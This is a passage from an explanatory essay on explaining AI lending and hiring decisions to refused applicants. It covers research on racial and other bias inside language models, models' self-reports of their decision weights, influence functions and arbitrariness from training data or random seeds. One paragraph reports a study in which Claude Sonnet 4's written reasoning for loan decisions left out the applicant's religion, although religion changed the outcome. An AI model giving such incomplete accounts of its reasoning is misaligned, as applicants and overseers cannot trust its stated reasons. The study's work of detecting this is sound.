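Inspecting a network can help show why a detail in an application mattered, which changing the application can't. In another test, Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured candidates linked to Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. A college might matter for its prestige or region as well as for what it suggests about race. But editing the models' internal representation of race, using an edit derived from a separate set of applications, also shrank this gap, which is fairly good evidence that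 the college had mattered because of race.

In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) had two small models decide on invented applicants to universities and jobs. Gemma 2B accepted 62% of university applicants with White names and about 50% of equally qualified applicants with Black names. Nguyen and Tan searched for the part of the model's internal activity that represented race and replaced it with the corresponding activity from an applicant of another race. For each applicant, they checked whether the resulting decision matched the one the model made when they changed the name instead.

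The two decisions matched in up to 85% of university cases and 84% of job cases, compared with about half by guessing. This is a good result for research, but about one applicant in seven would get the wrong answer about how a different name would have affected the decision.

Averaging this part of the activity across races reduced Gemma's inequality between groups by 57% for universities and 38% for jobs. The edit worked much less well when the format changed. When Nguyen and Tan presented university applications as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, it cut the acceptance rate from about 41% to 4%. Karvonen and Marks's edits carried over from made-up applications to real résumés, so the problem may come from these small models or from the method. Still, an engineer who had located race in a model's activity on one application form would need to check again if the bank changed the form.

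### Taking someone for an expert

A model might also estimate a person's ability from their race or gender and base its decision on that estimate. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for such an estimate in three small models. They compared each model's activity on sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with its activity on sentences by beginners and took the difference as a direction for expertise.

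They then pushed the models' activity along this direction while the models judged 111 résumés.

| Model | Hired after a push towards "novice" | Hired with no push | Hired after a push towards "expert" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

In a separate test, the models answered work-related questions from people who mentioned their race, gender or income. These details changed the models' estimates of the person's expertise, often without changing how complex the answers were. Income affected both the estimates and the complexity of the answers. Mentioning a relevant occupation usually reduced the differences in two of the models but often increased them in the third.

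A candidate could understand and dispute the explanation "the model rated you as a novice", much as she could dispute a recruiter's opinion of her. But these results are averages over many questions and résumés. They show that artificially changing a model's internal estimate of expertise can change a hiring decision. To establish that the estimate had changed the decision about one candidate, someone would have to set it to what it would have been without the irrelevant detail, then check whether the model's decision changed.

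### A mortgage model with equal approval rates

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Gemma-3-12B on 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. The applications in each pair had the same income, credit score, loan and location, but one had a typically White name and the other a typically Black name. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names, which is no meaningful difference.

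In 22 of the pairs, however, the model approved one application and refused the other. It approved only the application with the White name in 12 pairs and only the one with the Black name in 10, so the differences almost cancelled out. An applicant refused in one of these pairs could truthfully complain that another name would have got her the mortgage, even though an audit of the averages would find nothing. The cause might not be race, since any change of name could change the decision in a borderline case. Repeating the test with several names from each group would help to show whether it was.

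Tripathy and Buckmann also found that the average difference between the model's activity for Black and White names grew through the layers until the second-last one, then almost vanished in the last. To test whether this difference could affect decisions, they took 32 approved applications with White names and pushed the activity in the middle layers towards the average for Black names. The strongest push, 40 times the average difference, turned nearly all the approvals into refusals. Pushing refused applications with Black names towards the average for White names had much less effect. In another model, Qwen2.5-14B, decisions on applications with Black names were the easiest to reverse.

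Differences between names of the same race were smaller and had much less effect, so the model does seem to represent race in particular. But multiplying the difference by 40 produces a far larger change than a name normally would. Adding 40 times the difference between Maya's h2 and Jonas's would drop Jonas's score from 0.54 to −11.46, which wouldn't show that his area had counted against him. The experiment is evidence that race could influence this model's decisions under some conditions. The approval rates are better evidence of its actual influence, which was very small on average.

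Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found influences on loan decisions without looking inside the models. They had a language model suggest details that might matter, then added or removed each one and compared the decisions. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 refused one version of an application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Its reasoning for the refusal was that the applicant's debts were too high for the income, and its reasoning for the approval was that a good credit record outweighed the same debts. Neither mentioned religion as a factor.

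Over 2,500 applications, this model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Its reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where religion changed the decision. Arcuschin and colleagues classify an influence as unmentioned if the reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of such cases, so an applicant would have to check the reasoning in her own case to learn whether it cited religion.

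### A race feature in medical notes

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into features, to look for influences that nobody thought of in advance. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) applied them to two Gemma-2 models reading hospital discharge notes, only 4.3% of which mentioned the patient's race. They looked for the features that best predicted a patient's race. In both models, the most predictive feature responded to phrases such as "African American", but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and time in prison.

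They then strengthened this feature while the models read 500 summaries of hospital stays and judged whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of patients judged to be a risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening a feature for White patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger. None of the models' explanations gave race as a reason.

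Removing the feature had mixed results. When the smaller model wrote imaginary cases of cocaine abuse, 88% of the patients were Black. Removing the feature reduced this to 46%, while an instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced it only to 64%. But on more realistic tasks, such as judging a patient's risk of a disease from their notes or deciding whether to offer pain relief, removing several race features hardly changed the answers. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race worked better in four of the five tests. Karvonen and Marks found the reverse in hiring, where instructions failed and internal edits succeeded, so neither remedy is reliable in every setting.

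Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic notes, information about race may be mixed with medical information. If so, removing one would damage the other, and an engineer who found that a medical feature had influenced a decision would still have to ask whether it was "race information in disguise".

Other studies suggest that race is hard to isolate. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, found that medical models kept information about gender mainly in their middle layers, where changing it altered a patient's predicted risk of depression. Information about race was more spread out. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) found race and ethnicity spread over many features, with some models relying more on geography and others on language or culture. Using sparse autoencoders, Tripathy and Buckmann found no race feature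 in the mortgage model, although their other tests showed that the model contained information about race. A bank that searched its model for such a feature and found none would therefore have only weak evidence that race did not affect its decisions.

The labels on features can also be wrong when applied to a different kind of text. Ahsan and Wallace started with published labels based on general text. In hospital notes, a feature labeled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" responded to heart valve replacements. Another, supposedly about building highways, responded to blood vessels, probably because of the word "bypass". Someone explaining a loan decision would need to check each label against loan applications.

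### Models that report their own weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether language models can say how they weigh the facts in a decision. To check the answers, they invented 100 customers who each chose between two options, such as Macbeth, who was shopping for a flat. They gave each customer random weights, from −100 to 100, for five attributes such as floor area and ceiling height. Then they trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each customer, without showing the models the weights.

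After the training, Plunkett and colleagues used a fresh set of each model's choices to work out the weights it was actually using. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it was weighting each attribute. They then trained the models a second time, on examples of correct reports, and tested them on customers whose weights were not in those examples. The table shows the correlation between the reported weights and the actual ones.

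| Weights the model reported | Model | Before training in self-report | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights it had learned | GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Random weights it had learned | GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Its own weights, for new customers | GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Its own weights, for new customers | GPT-4o-mini | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Common sense doesn't explain the results in the first two rows, because versions of the models that had never seen the choices scored only 0.10 and −0.01. The last two rows show that training in self-report also helped with preferences the researchers hadn't instilled. But a correlation of 0.75 still leaves about 44% of the variation in the actual weights unexplained. A report that is fairly accurate over hundreds of weights can be badly wrong about the one that matters to a particular applicant.

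Plunkett and colleagues leave open how the models did it. Learning to choose like Macbeth might also have taught the models a fact about Macbeth, which they could recall without examining how they were deciding. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes this question as unresolved. The difference would matter to applicants if a model's way of deciding later changed, because the remembered fact could then be out of date.

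Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for the answer in the model's internal parts. They trained Qwen3-32B on the same kind of choices, with no examples of self-report. The model learned to make the choices before it learned to report how it made them. Early in training, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the target weights, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. Later, these figures rose to 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller models never learned to report accurately, and two of them tended to report the opposite of the weights they were using.

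Atkinson and colleagues then trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on the choices of one new customer. One model in each pair reported its weights accurately and the other didn't. They measured which parts of each model's newly trained weights mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The similarity between the two patterns averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others, where 1 is a perfect match. As a check, they switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of their behaviour.

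This suggests that an accurate report often draws on the same parts of the network as the decision. If a bank could show this for its model, it would have a good reason to trust the model's account of a refusal. But the two groups overlap, so the test can't yet be used to judge a single model. Atkinson and colleagues note that an accurate model with low similarity might be right for the wrong reasons, like an official who correctly guesses why he refused a claim.

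Researchers still disagree about how much special access models have to their own workings. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models trained to describe their own features, and the effects of changing their own activity, did so more accurately than other models trained to describe the same things. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that models can sometimes detect a concept that researchers have inserted into their activity. But it also cites a study in which models estimated a setting that controls randomness no better for themselves than for other models. Some apparent self-knowledge may therefore be general knowledge about how language models behave.

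### What one person could be told

Taken together, these experiments indicate what a deployer might be able to tell a refused applicant about a language model's decision.

| Her question | Shown for single decisions | Shown only for averages or groups |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts about me did the model pick up? | Which words in a file activate a given feature | That models infer race from names and colleges, and form an estimate of expertise |
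| Did my race, gender or religion make a difference? | Yes, by changing the detail and running the application again. Replacing the internal signal for race gives the same answer in up to 85% of cases | The size of the gap between groups, and how far an internal edit reduces it |
| Was the stated reason at work? | Only that something the reasoning left out reversed the decision | That trained models' reports roughly match their real weights |
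| Did an irrelevant detail or an error tip the result? | Yes for an irrelevant sentence. The same test would work for an error, once somebody suspected one | How often a given detail changes decisions |

The first question is easy to confuse with the others. A model can detect a fact without using it, as the mortgage model mostly did with race. Telling an applicant that the model had detected her ethnicity would alarm her but would not tell her whether her ethnicity had affected the decision on her mortgage.

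Most of the evidence in the middle column comes from changing an application and running the model on it again. A deployer can do this even if it rents a model whose weights are secret. But the method reveals only the effects of changes somebody thinks to make, and it can mislead if the model's answers vary between runs. Arcuschin and colleagues collected one response to each version of an application, so a bank should repeat the test several times before telling an applicant that a sentence about her religion decided her case.

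Inspecting a network adds most when it explains why a detail mattered, as with the colleges, or reveals an association nobody had suspected, as with the hospital notes. So far the evidence for both comes from averages or from deliberately exaggerating activity inside the network. Confirming a stated reason is harder than showing that something was left out. If changing a candidate's race reverses the decision, the written reasons are incomplete, but an unchanged decision doesn't rule out that they are false in some other way.

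Most of the models are also small or, by late 2026, old. Newer models may have larger or smaller gaps, and the self-reports of a model not trained to give them may be less accurate than the best figures above.

### What to call h2

All of these researchers had to decide for themselves which influences were improper. Fuentes and Mueller count race, gender and income as irrelevant to someone's expertise, and education as relevant. Nguyen and Tan expect applicants with the same qualifications to get the same decision, though they acknowledge that fairness can depend on context. Ahsan and Wallace chose medical tasks in which race shouldn't matter, because in other tasks race can be linked to something a doctor needs to know. Karvonen and Marks set out to remove gaps that favoured Black and female candidates, which a supporter of affirmative action might want to keep. Arcuschin and colleagues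 use "bias" only to mean a consistent effect on decisions, and leave the question of whether the effect is appropriate for a later review.

These are reasonable choices, but nobody could have inferred them from the models' activity. Even the name of a feature can depend on facts outside the network. Suppose that 80% of the applicants from a minority group in Maya's city live in areas with a default rate of 0.4, compared with 20% of other applicants, and that the remaining applicants in both groups live in areas where the rate is below 0.2. Then h2 lowers scores by an average of 0.24 for the minority group and 0.06 for other applicants.

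The bank might call h2 "area risk", since it responds only to the default rate. A minority applicant from a low-default area loses nothing, and a White applicant from Maya's street loses 0.30. Maya might call it "a stand-in for race", since her group loses four times as much from it on average. Both descriptions are accurate. If the two groups were spread evenly across the city, only the bank's name would still fit, even though the network's weights would be the same.

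Choosing between the names wouldn't settle whether the bank may use h2 either. An engineer could help Maya and the bank by measuring how much each group loses and how much accuracy the bank would lose without h2, though the second measurement needs the bank's records of who repaid. These measurements wouldn't determine how much unfairness a more accurate prediction is worth.

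## Training history and the influence of individual training examples

The bank's records of who repaid also explain why the network has a unit like h2. An engineer can tell Maya how the present network produced her score, but would need those records to explain how the network came to work that way.

When most research explained a prediction in terms of the model that made it, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked where the model itself had come from. Training-data attribution methods estimate how much individual training examples contributed to a model's output.

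In principle, anyone who has the data, the training program and all its random choices can run the training again and get the same weights. But different histories can produce the same weights, so even complete knowledge of the mechanism isn't enough to work out the history. A weight of −1.5 might reflect the records of ten thousand borrowers or of thirty, or an employee might have typed it in.

### One default among ten

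Suppose a lender estimates an applicant's risk as the default rate among ten past borrowers of the same type, and refuses anyone whose estimate is above 0.35. Four of the ten borrowers of Hanna's type defaulted, so her estimated risk is 0.40 and the lender refuses her.

If one of the four defaulters had never borrowed, the rate would have been 3/9, or about 0.33, and Hanna would have got her loan.

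Checking this took one extra division. With a large network, someone would have to repeat the whole training without that borrower, which researchers call leave-one-out retraining. Koh and Liang adapted a shortcut from statistics, the influence function, which estimates the effect of a removal without retraining:

I(z) = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

change in θ if z is removed ≈ −(1/n) × I(z)

| Symbol | Meaning | For Hanna |
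|---|---|---|
| z | The training example in question | One defaulter, recorded as 1 (a borrower who repaid is a 0) |
| n | The number of training examples | 10 |
| θ | What the model has learned | The estimated risk, 0.40 |
| L(z, θ) | The loss, or how badly the model fits z | (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36 |
| ∇L(z, θ) | The gradient, or how fast that loss changes as θ rises | 2 × (0.40 − 1) = −1.2 |
| H | The Hessian, or how sharply the average loss curves, which measures how strongly the data resist a change in θ | 2 |
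| I(z) | The influence, or how fast θ would rise if z counted for more | 1.2 ÷ 2 = 0.6 |

Removing the defaulter should therefore change the estimate by about −0.6 ÷ 10 = −0.06, from 0.40 to 0.34. The true figure is 0.33. The formula is slightly off because it uses the effect of a tiny reduction in the defaulter's weight to estimate the effect of removing them completely, as if the estimate changed at a constant rate. The predicted decision is still correct here, but with a cut-off of 0.335 the formula would have wrongly predicted another refusal.

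In a network, θ is the full list of weights. One more multiplication turns the change in the weights into a change in the model's loss on a new case:

I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The new term measures how sensitive the result for the new case, z_test, is to each weight. A borrower in the training data can have a large effect on the network but hardly any on a particular applicant's result, if that result barely depends on the weights that changed.

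Removing any of the other three defaulters would also have got Hanna her loan, so it would be wrong to single out one of them as the reason she was refused. The number of defaulters the lender would have to remove also depends on the size of the file. If 400 of 1,000 borrowers had defaulted, her estimated risk would still be 0.40, but the lender would have to remove 77 defaulters before it approved her. Someone who knew only that the model compares 0.40 with 0.35 could not tell which file the estimate came from.

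### From handwritten digits to language models

Koh and Liang tested the formula on a simple model that recognises handwritten digits. They chose a digit the model had misclassified and found the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on that mistake. When they removed each of these images in turn and retrained the model, the actual effects on the mistake closely matched the estimates.

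"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" showed that the training examples most similar to a case need not be the most influential. In a model that told 1s from 7s, one training image of a 7 made the model less likely to recognise another 7, because the model treated the two images as very different. Examples that a model fits badly tend to have more influence, so a few unusual cases can strongly affect its predictions.

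In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to language models, including one with 52 billion parameters. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports that the influential passages in that work tended to resemble the model's output in surface features rather than meaning, although the similarities were more abstract in larger models.

The formula assumes that the weights have a single best setting and that training finds it. This is true of Hanna's average but not of most neural networks. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that practical influence calculations can measure something other than the effect of deleting an example.

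Chance makes the estimates hard to check. Training starts from arbitrary weights and usually shuffles the examples, so two runs on the same data give different networks. Researchers need roughly a hundred times as many runs to measure one example's effect ten times as precisely, according to the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022). One check in *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs of a small language model to measure the effects of removing 50 passages.

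### This network or a typical one

Hanna wants to know about the specific model that refused her. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, point out that most attribution methods instead estimate how a newly trained model would behave on average if the data changed. Their own method fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples, so that only changes to the data can affect the result. It then works backwards through every step of training to calculate how the output would change if each example counted slightly more or less.

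To test the method, they removed a random 1% of the training data, retrained the model, and compared the method's predictions with the actual results. On an image classifier, the rank correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for older methods. On the language model Gemma-2B, it was 0.97, and the older methods did no better than guessing.

The predictions became less accurate as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data. The method also needs a training process that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, which many standard ones don't. Explaining a single output takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, so a bank might do it for a disputed refusal but not for every refusal letter. Because 1% of a loan file can be hundreds of people, the test doesn't show how well the method would isolate one person's influence.

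Other recent scores are lower, although the tests differ. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026), a standard approximation of the influence function reached a correlation of 0.464 on a small language model trained on random halves of the data.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) accounts for chance in training instead of holding it fixed. On this account, a data set can produce a range of possible networks, and an example is influential if removing it changes the average result, how widely the results vary, or both. In one simulated task, removing a certain example shifted the average only modestly but made the results much less certain.

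Suppose a lender trains a model three times and gets these estimates of one applicant's risk:

| Training data | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average | Decisions with a cut-off of 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a certain borrower | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 | Three approvals |
| Without that borrower | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.33 | Two approvals, one refusal |

A method that compared only the averages would report that the borrower had no influence. The applicant might disagree.

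Mlodozeniec and colleagues also defend influence functions against the finding that they predict leave-one-out retraining badly. Removing one example from a large data set usually has a tiny effect, which the randomness of training can easily hide even if the estimate is right. They proved that, under certain conditions, following an example's effect through a long training run gives nearly the same answer as the influence-function formula. The proof does not assume that the weights have a single best setting. Their experiments used small models.

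An applicant could use Ilyas and Engstrom's method to learn whether particular borrowers' records changed her result, and the distributional approach to learn how much that result depended on luck.

### Finding the responsible examples

A method can predict the effect of removing random data and still be poor at identifying the examples behind a particular output. To test this, Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of language models, the first on all the text and the second on the same text without any sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. If only the first model got a test question right, the removed sentences were probably responsible. The researchers then counted how many of the ten sentences with the highest influence scores were among those removed.

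For phrases such as "there are few cars", as many as 86% of the top sentences were the right kind. For sentences such as "the boy hurt himself", at most 30% were, while a simple text search found the right kind every time. For facts, the figure was at most 35%, and for one such as Paris being the capital of France, most of the top sentences mentioned only the city or only the country.

These may not all be mistakes, because a model may learn something about France from sentences that never mention Paris. But Sindlinger and colleagues warn that influence scores can lead to "unwarranted blame". Their models were small, and they trained each version only once. Other comparisons also conflict. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that text search beats influence-based methods on some tests and does worse on others.

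The scores above compare each sentence's influence on a correct statement with its influence on an incorrect version, such as "the boy hurt herself". For two of the four grammatical patterns, the correct statement alone was not enough. Questions about training history therefore need a contrast too. The borrowers whose records explain why a bank refused Maya rather than approving her may not be the ones whose records explain why her score was 0.24 rather than 0.20.

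*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces individual neurons, attention heads and features back to the training examples that shaped them. The researchers checked the results by removing or adding examples during training. Applied to Maya's network, such a method might identify the borrowers whose records gave h2 its weight, but someone would still have to find out why those people had defaulted.

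### When one stranger changes the result

Hanna's lender relied on only ten borrowers, so it isn't surprising that one of them could decide her case. Black and Fredrikson (2021), in *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, found that one person can also change a result when the training data includes thousands. They define an applicant's leave-one-out unfairness as the most that removing one person from the training data could change the probability of any result for her. For Hanna it is 1, the maximum, because removing a defaulter turns a certain refusal into a certain approval.

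Black and Fredrikson trained neural networks on several data sets. They then removed 100 examples one at a time (50 for the photographs), retrained after each removal with the same starting weights, and counted the people whose result changed at least once.

| Task | Accuracy | Cases in which the result changed |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether someone is creditworthy | 75% | 7% |
| Predicting whether someone earns over $50,000 | 84% | 10% |
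| Judging whether two photographs show the same person | 87% | 77% |

Testing more removals could only have raised these shares. The last figure is less certain because the program also chose pairs of photographs at random during training, but a smaller test with fixed pairs gave similar results.

In the income task, the researchers removed a 39-year-old man who worked in the service industry and had left school in 11th grade. With him in the data, the network predicted with a confidence of 0.87 that a self-employed 51-year-old woman with a degree earned over $50,000, but without him it predicted that she did not. Removing him changed 603 predictions, about 2% of the data set.

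If a lender had used this prediction, the decision about the woman would have depended on the man's record. But nothing obvious connects them, and she could do nothing with the information. The lender also couldn't reassure her that only borderline cases are affected, because the network's prediction about her had fairly high confidence. Black and Fredrikson argue that a decision is unfair if it depends on whether some unrelated person happened to be in the data.

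Differential privacy is one known protection. It adds randomness to training so that no single record can have much effect. Black and Fredrikson prove that it limits leave-one-out unfairness to e^ε − 1 + δ, where ε and δ measure how strict the protection is. If ε is 0.1 and δ is close to zero, removing one person from the training data can change an applicant's chance of refusal by at most about 10.5 percentage points. But the added randomness may make the applicant's result depend more on chance, even as it depends less on any other person's record.

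### When the difference-maker is a random seed

A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, including a network's starting weights. With a different seed, the same program and data can produce an equally accurate network that disagrees with the original about some people. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), which examines medical diagnosis, reports that such networks disagree with each other roughly as often as they are wrong. At that rate, two networks that each judge 90% of applicants correctly will probably disagree on roughly 10% of them.

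In the worst case, the two networks would disagree 20% of the time, if they never made the same mistake. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of models that predict reoffending, argues that real disagreement may be much lower than such calculations suggest, because good models often make the same predictions. A person who reads the score may also overrule it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely tested whether disagreements between models change a person's final decision.

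Suppose a bank trains ten equally accurate networks, seven of which would approve a certain applicant. The bank uses one of the other three and refuses her. She can get as good an answer as Maya to the outcome reading of "why me?", because the network still determines how much more she would have had to earn to be approved. But she might also ask why her short credit history counts so heavily, when it would have counted for less in the seven networks that would approve her. The answer is that training with this seed produced that weighting. The bank had reasons to train a network and to use only one, but no reason to choose this one over the others.

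The seed explains the refusal but does not justify it, and its exact value is far too specific to be a helpful explanation. "You are one of the applicants about whom equally good networks disagree" would be a more proportional explanation, and it would give her grounds to ask a person to look at her file. An engineer who knew everything about the network in use could not tell her this without training other networks.

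The bank might reply that a lottery can be a fair way to choose between people with equally good claims. This would be more convincing if the bank disclosed the lottery, since people who enter one usually know that it is a lottery. They also get a fresh chance the next time, but the bank draws its seed once and will use the resulting network to refuse the same application every time she submits it. If other lenders buy the same network, they will refuse her too. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) cites research in which people affected by this kind of arbitrariness considered it unfair.

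Averaging the ten networks would make the seed matter less but would not remove the luck in collecting the data. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) treats this luck as a separate source of arbitrariness, which the people building a model can't control. In Hanna's case, even if 30% of all borrowers of her type default, which is below the lender's cut-off, a random group of ten will include four or more defaulters about a third of the time.

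### Explaining a refusal by a similar case

A lender's refusal letter could also describe an earlier borrower from the training data who was similar to the applicant. In Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues' *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), people judged this kind of explanation and three others for invented refusals and other bad outcomes in areas such as loans, car insurance and promotion at work.

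| Style | What the person learns |
|---|---|
| Input influence | How strongly each fact about them counted for or against them |
| Sensitivity | How much each fact would have had to differ to change the result |
| Case-based | What happened to a very similar person in the training data |
| Demographic | How often people of the same age, sex or occupation get each result |

In one example, an insurer denies a driver called Sarah its cheapest rate. The case-based explanation she receives is about Claire, a previous customer of about the same age with similar driving habits, who had an accident the following year.

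When 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same decision, they tended to think the process less fair and the factors less appropriate with the case-based explanation than with the sensitivity explanation. For loans, they also thought the applicant deserved the result less. In a larger study, 325 people each saw only one style or no explanation, and most of the differences disappeared. A refused applicant usually gets one letter, so the larger study is probably closer to her situation. In both studies, the decisions were fictional and affected someone other than the participant.

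Interviews with another 19 people suggest why a similar case can be unconvincing. One participant pointed out that the earlier person might have done badly for other reasons. Responding to a different case, the same participant assumed the system must have "looked at more than just John".

That participant was right about how such systems usually work. Claire is the customer most like Sarah, but removing her from the data might not have changed Sarah's premium. Koh and Liang's 7s and the 39-year-old man show that the most influential example can look quite different from the case it affects. A lender could therefore name a similar borrower who made no difference to the decision, or an influential borrower who seems irrelevant. Neither would help an applicant much, and naming either could breach that borrower's privacy.

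### Judged by other people's records

Some of the people Binns and colleagues interviewed objected to the basis of the decision as well as the wording. One thought a lender should consider whether an applicant could repay, "not characteristics of others who couldn't pay back the loan". Hanna could make the same objection, because she has never missed a payment and the defaults of four people she has never met counted against her.

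Her lender can reply that it is predicting what she will do, not punishing her for what they did, and that all prediction generalises from other cases. Even a missed payment on her own record is a bad sign only because many borrowers who missed payments went on to default. A loan officer with thirty years' experience also judges each new applicant by earlier ones, though less systematically. If lenders could not learn from other people's records, they could not tell a safe loan from a risky one. Some participants accepted this reasoning, including one who thought it made sense to charge a young man more for car insurance because young men have more accidents.

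This is a good reply to the general objection, but it doesn't answer some narrower ones. Hanna can object that ten people are too few to generalise from, or that the lender ignored facts that set her apart from the four who defaulted. People also seem to care whether a prediction is based on something the applicant did. One participant thought it was fine for a lender to refuse a man because of his existing debts, while another objected to judging people by their sex or birthplace because nobody chooses either.

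Maya's complaint is stronger than Hanna's because other people's conduct counts against her in two ways. As with every applicant, past borrowers' records shaped all the weights in her network, including those on income and credit history. But the bank also recorded the default rate in her area on her application, as the third fact about her. The bank has to learn from past borrowers to build a network, but it could do so using only their incomes and credit histories. The reply that all prediction generalises therefore justifies learning from past borrowers, but not including the default rate in her area.
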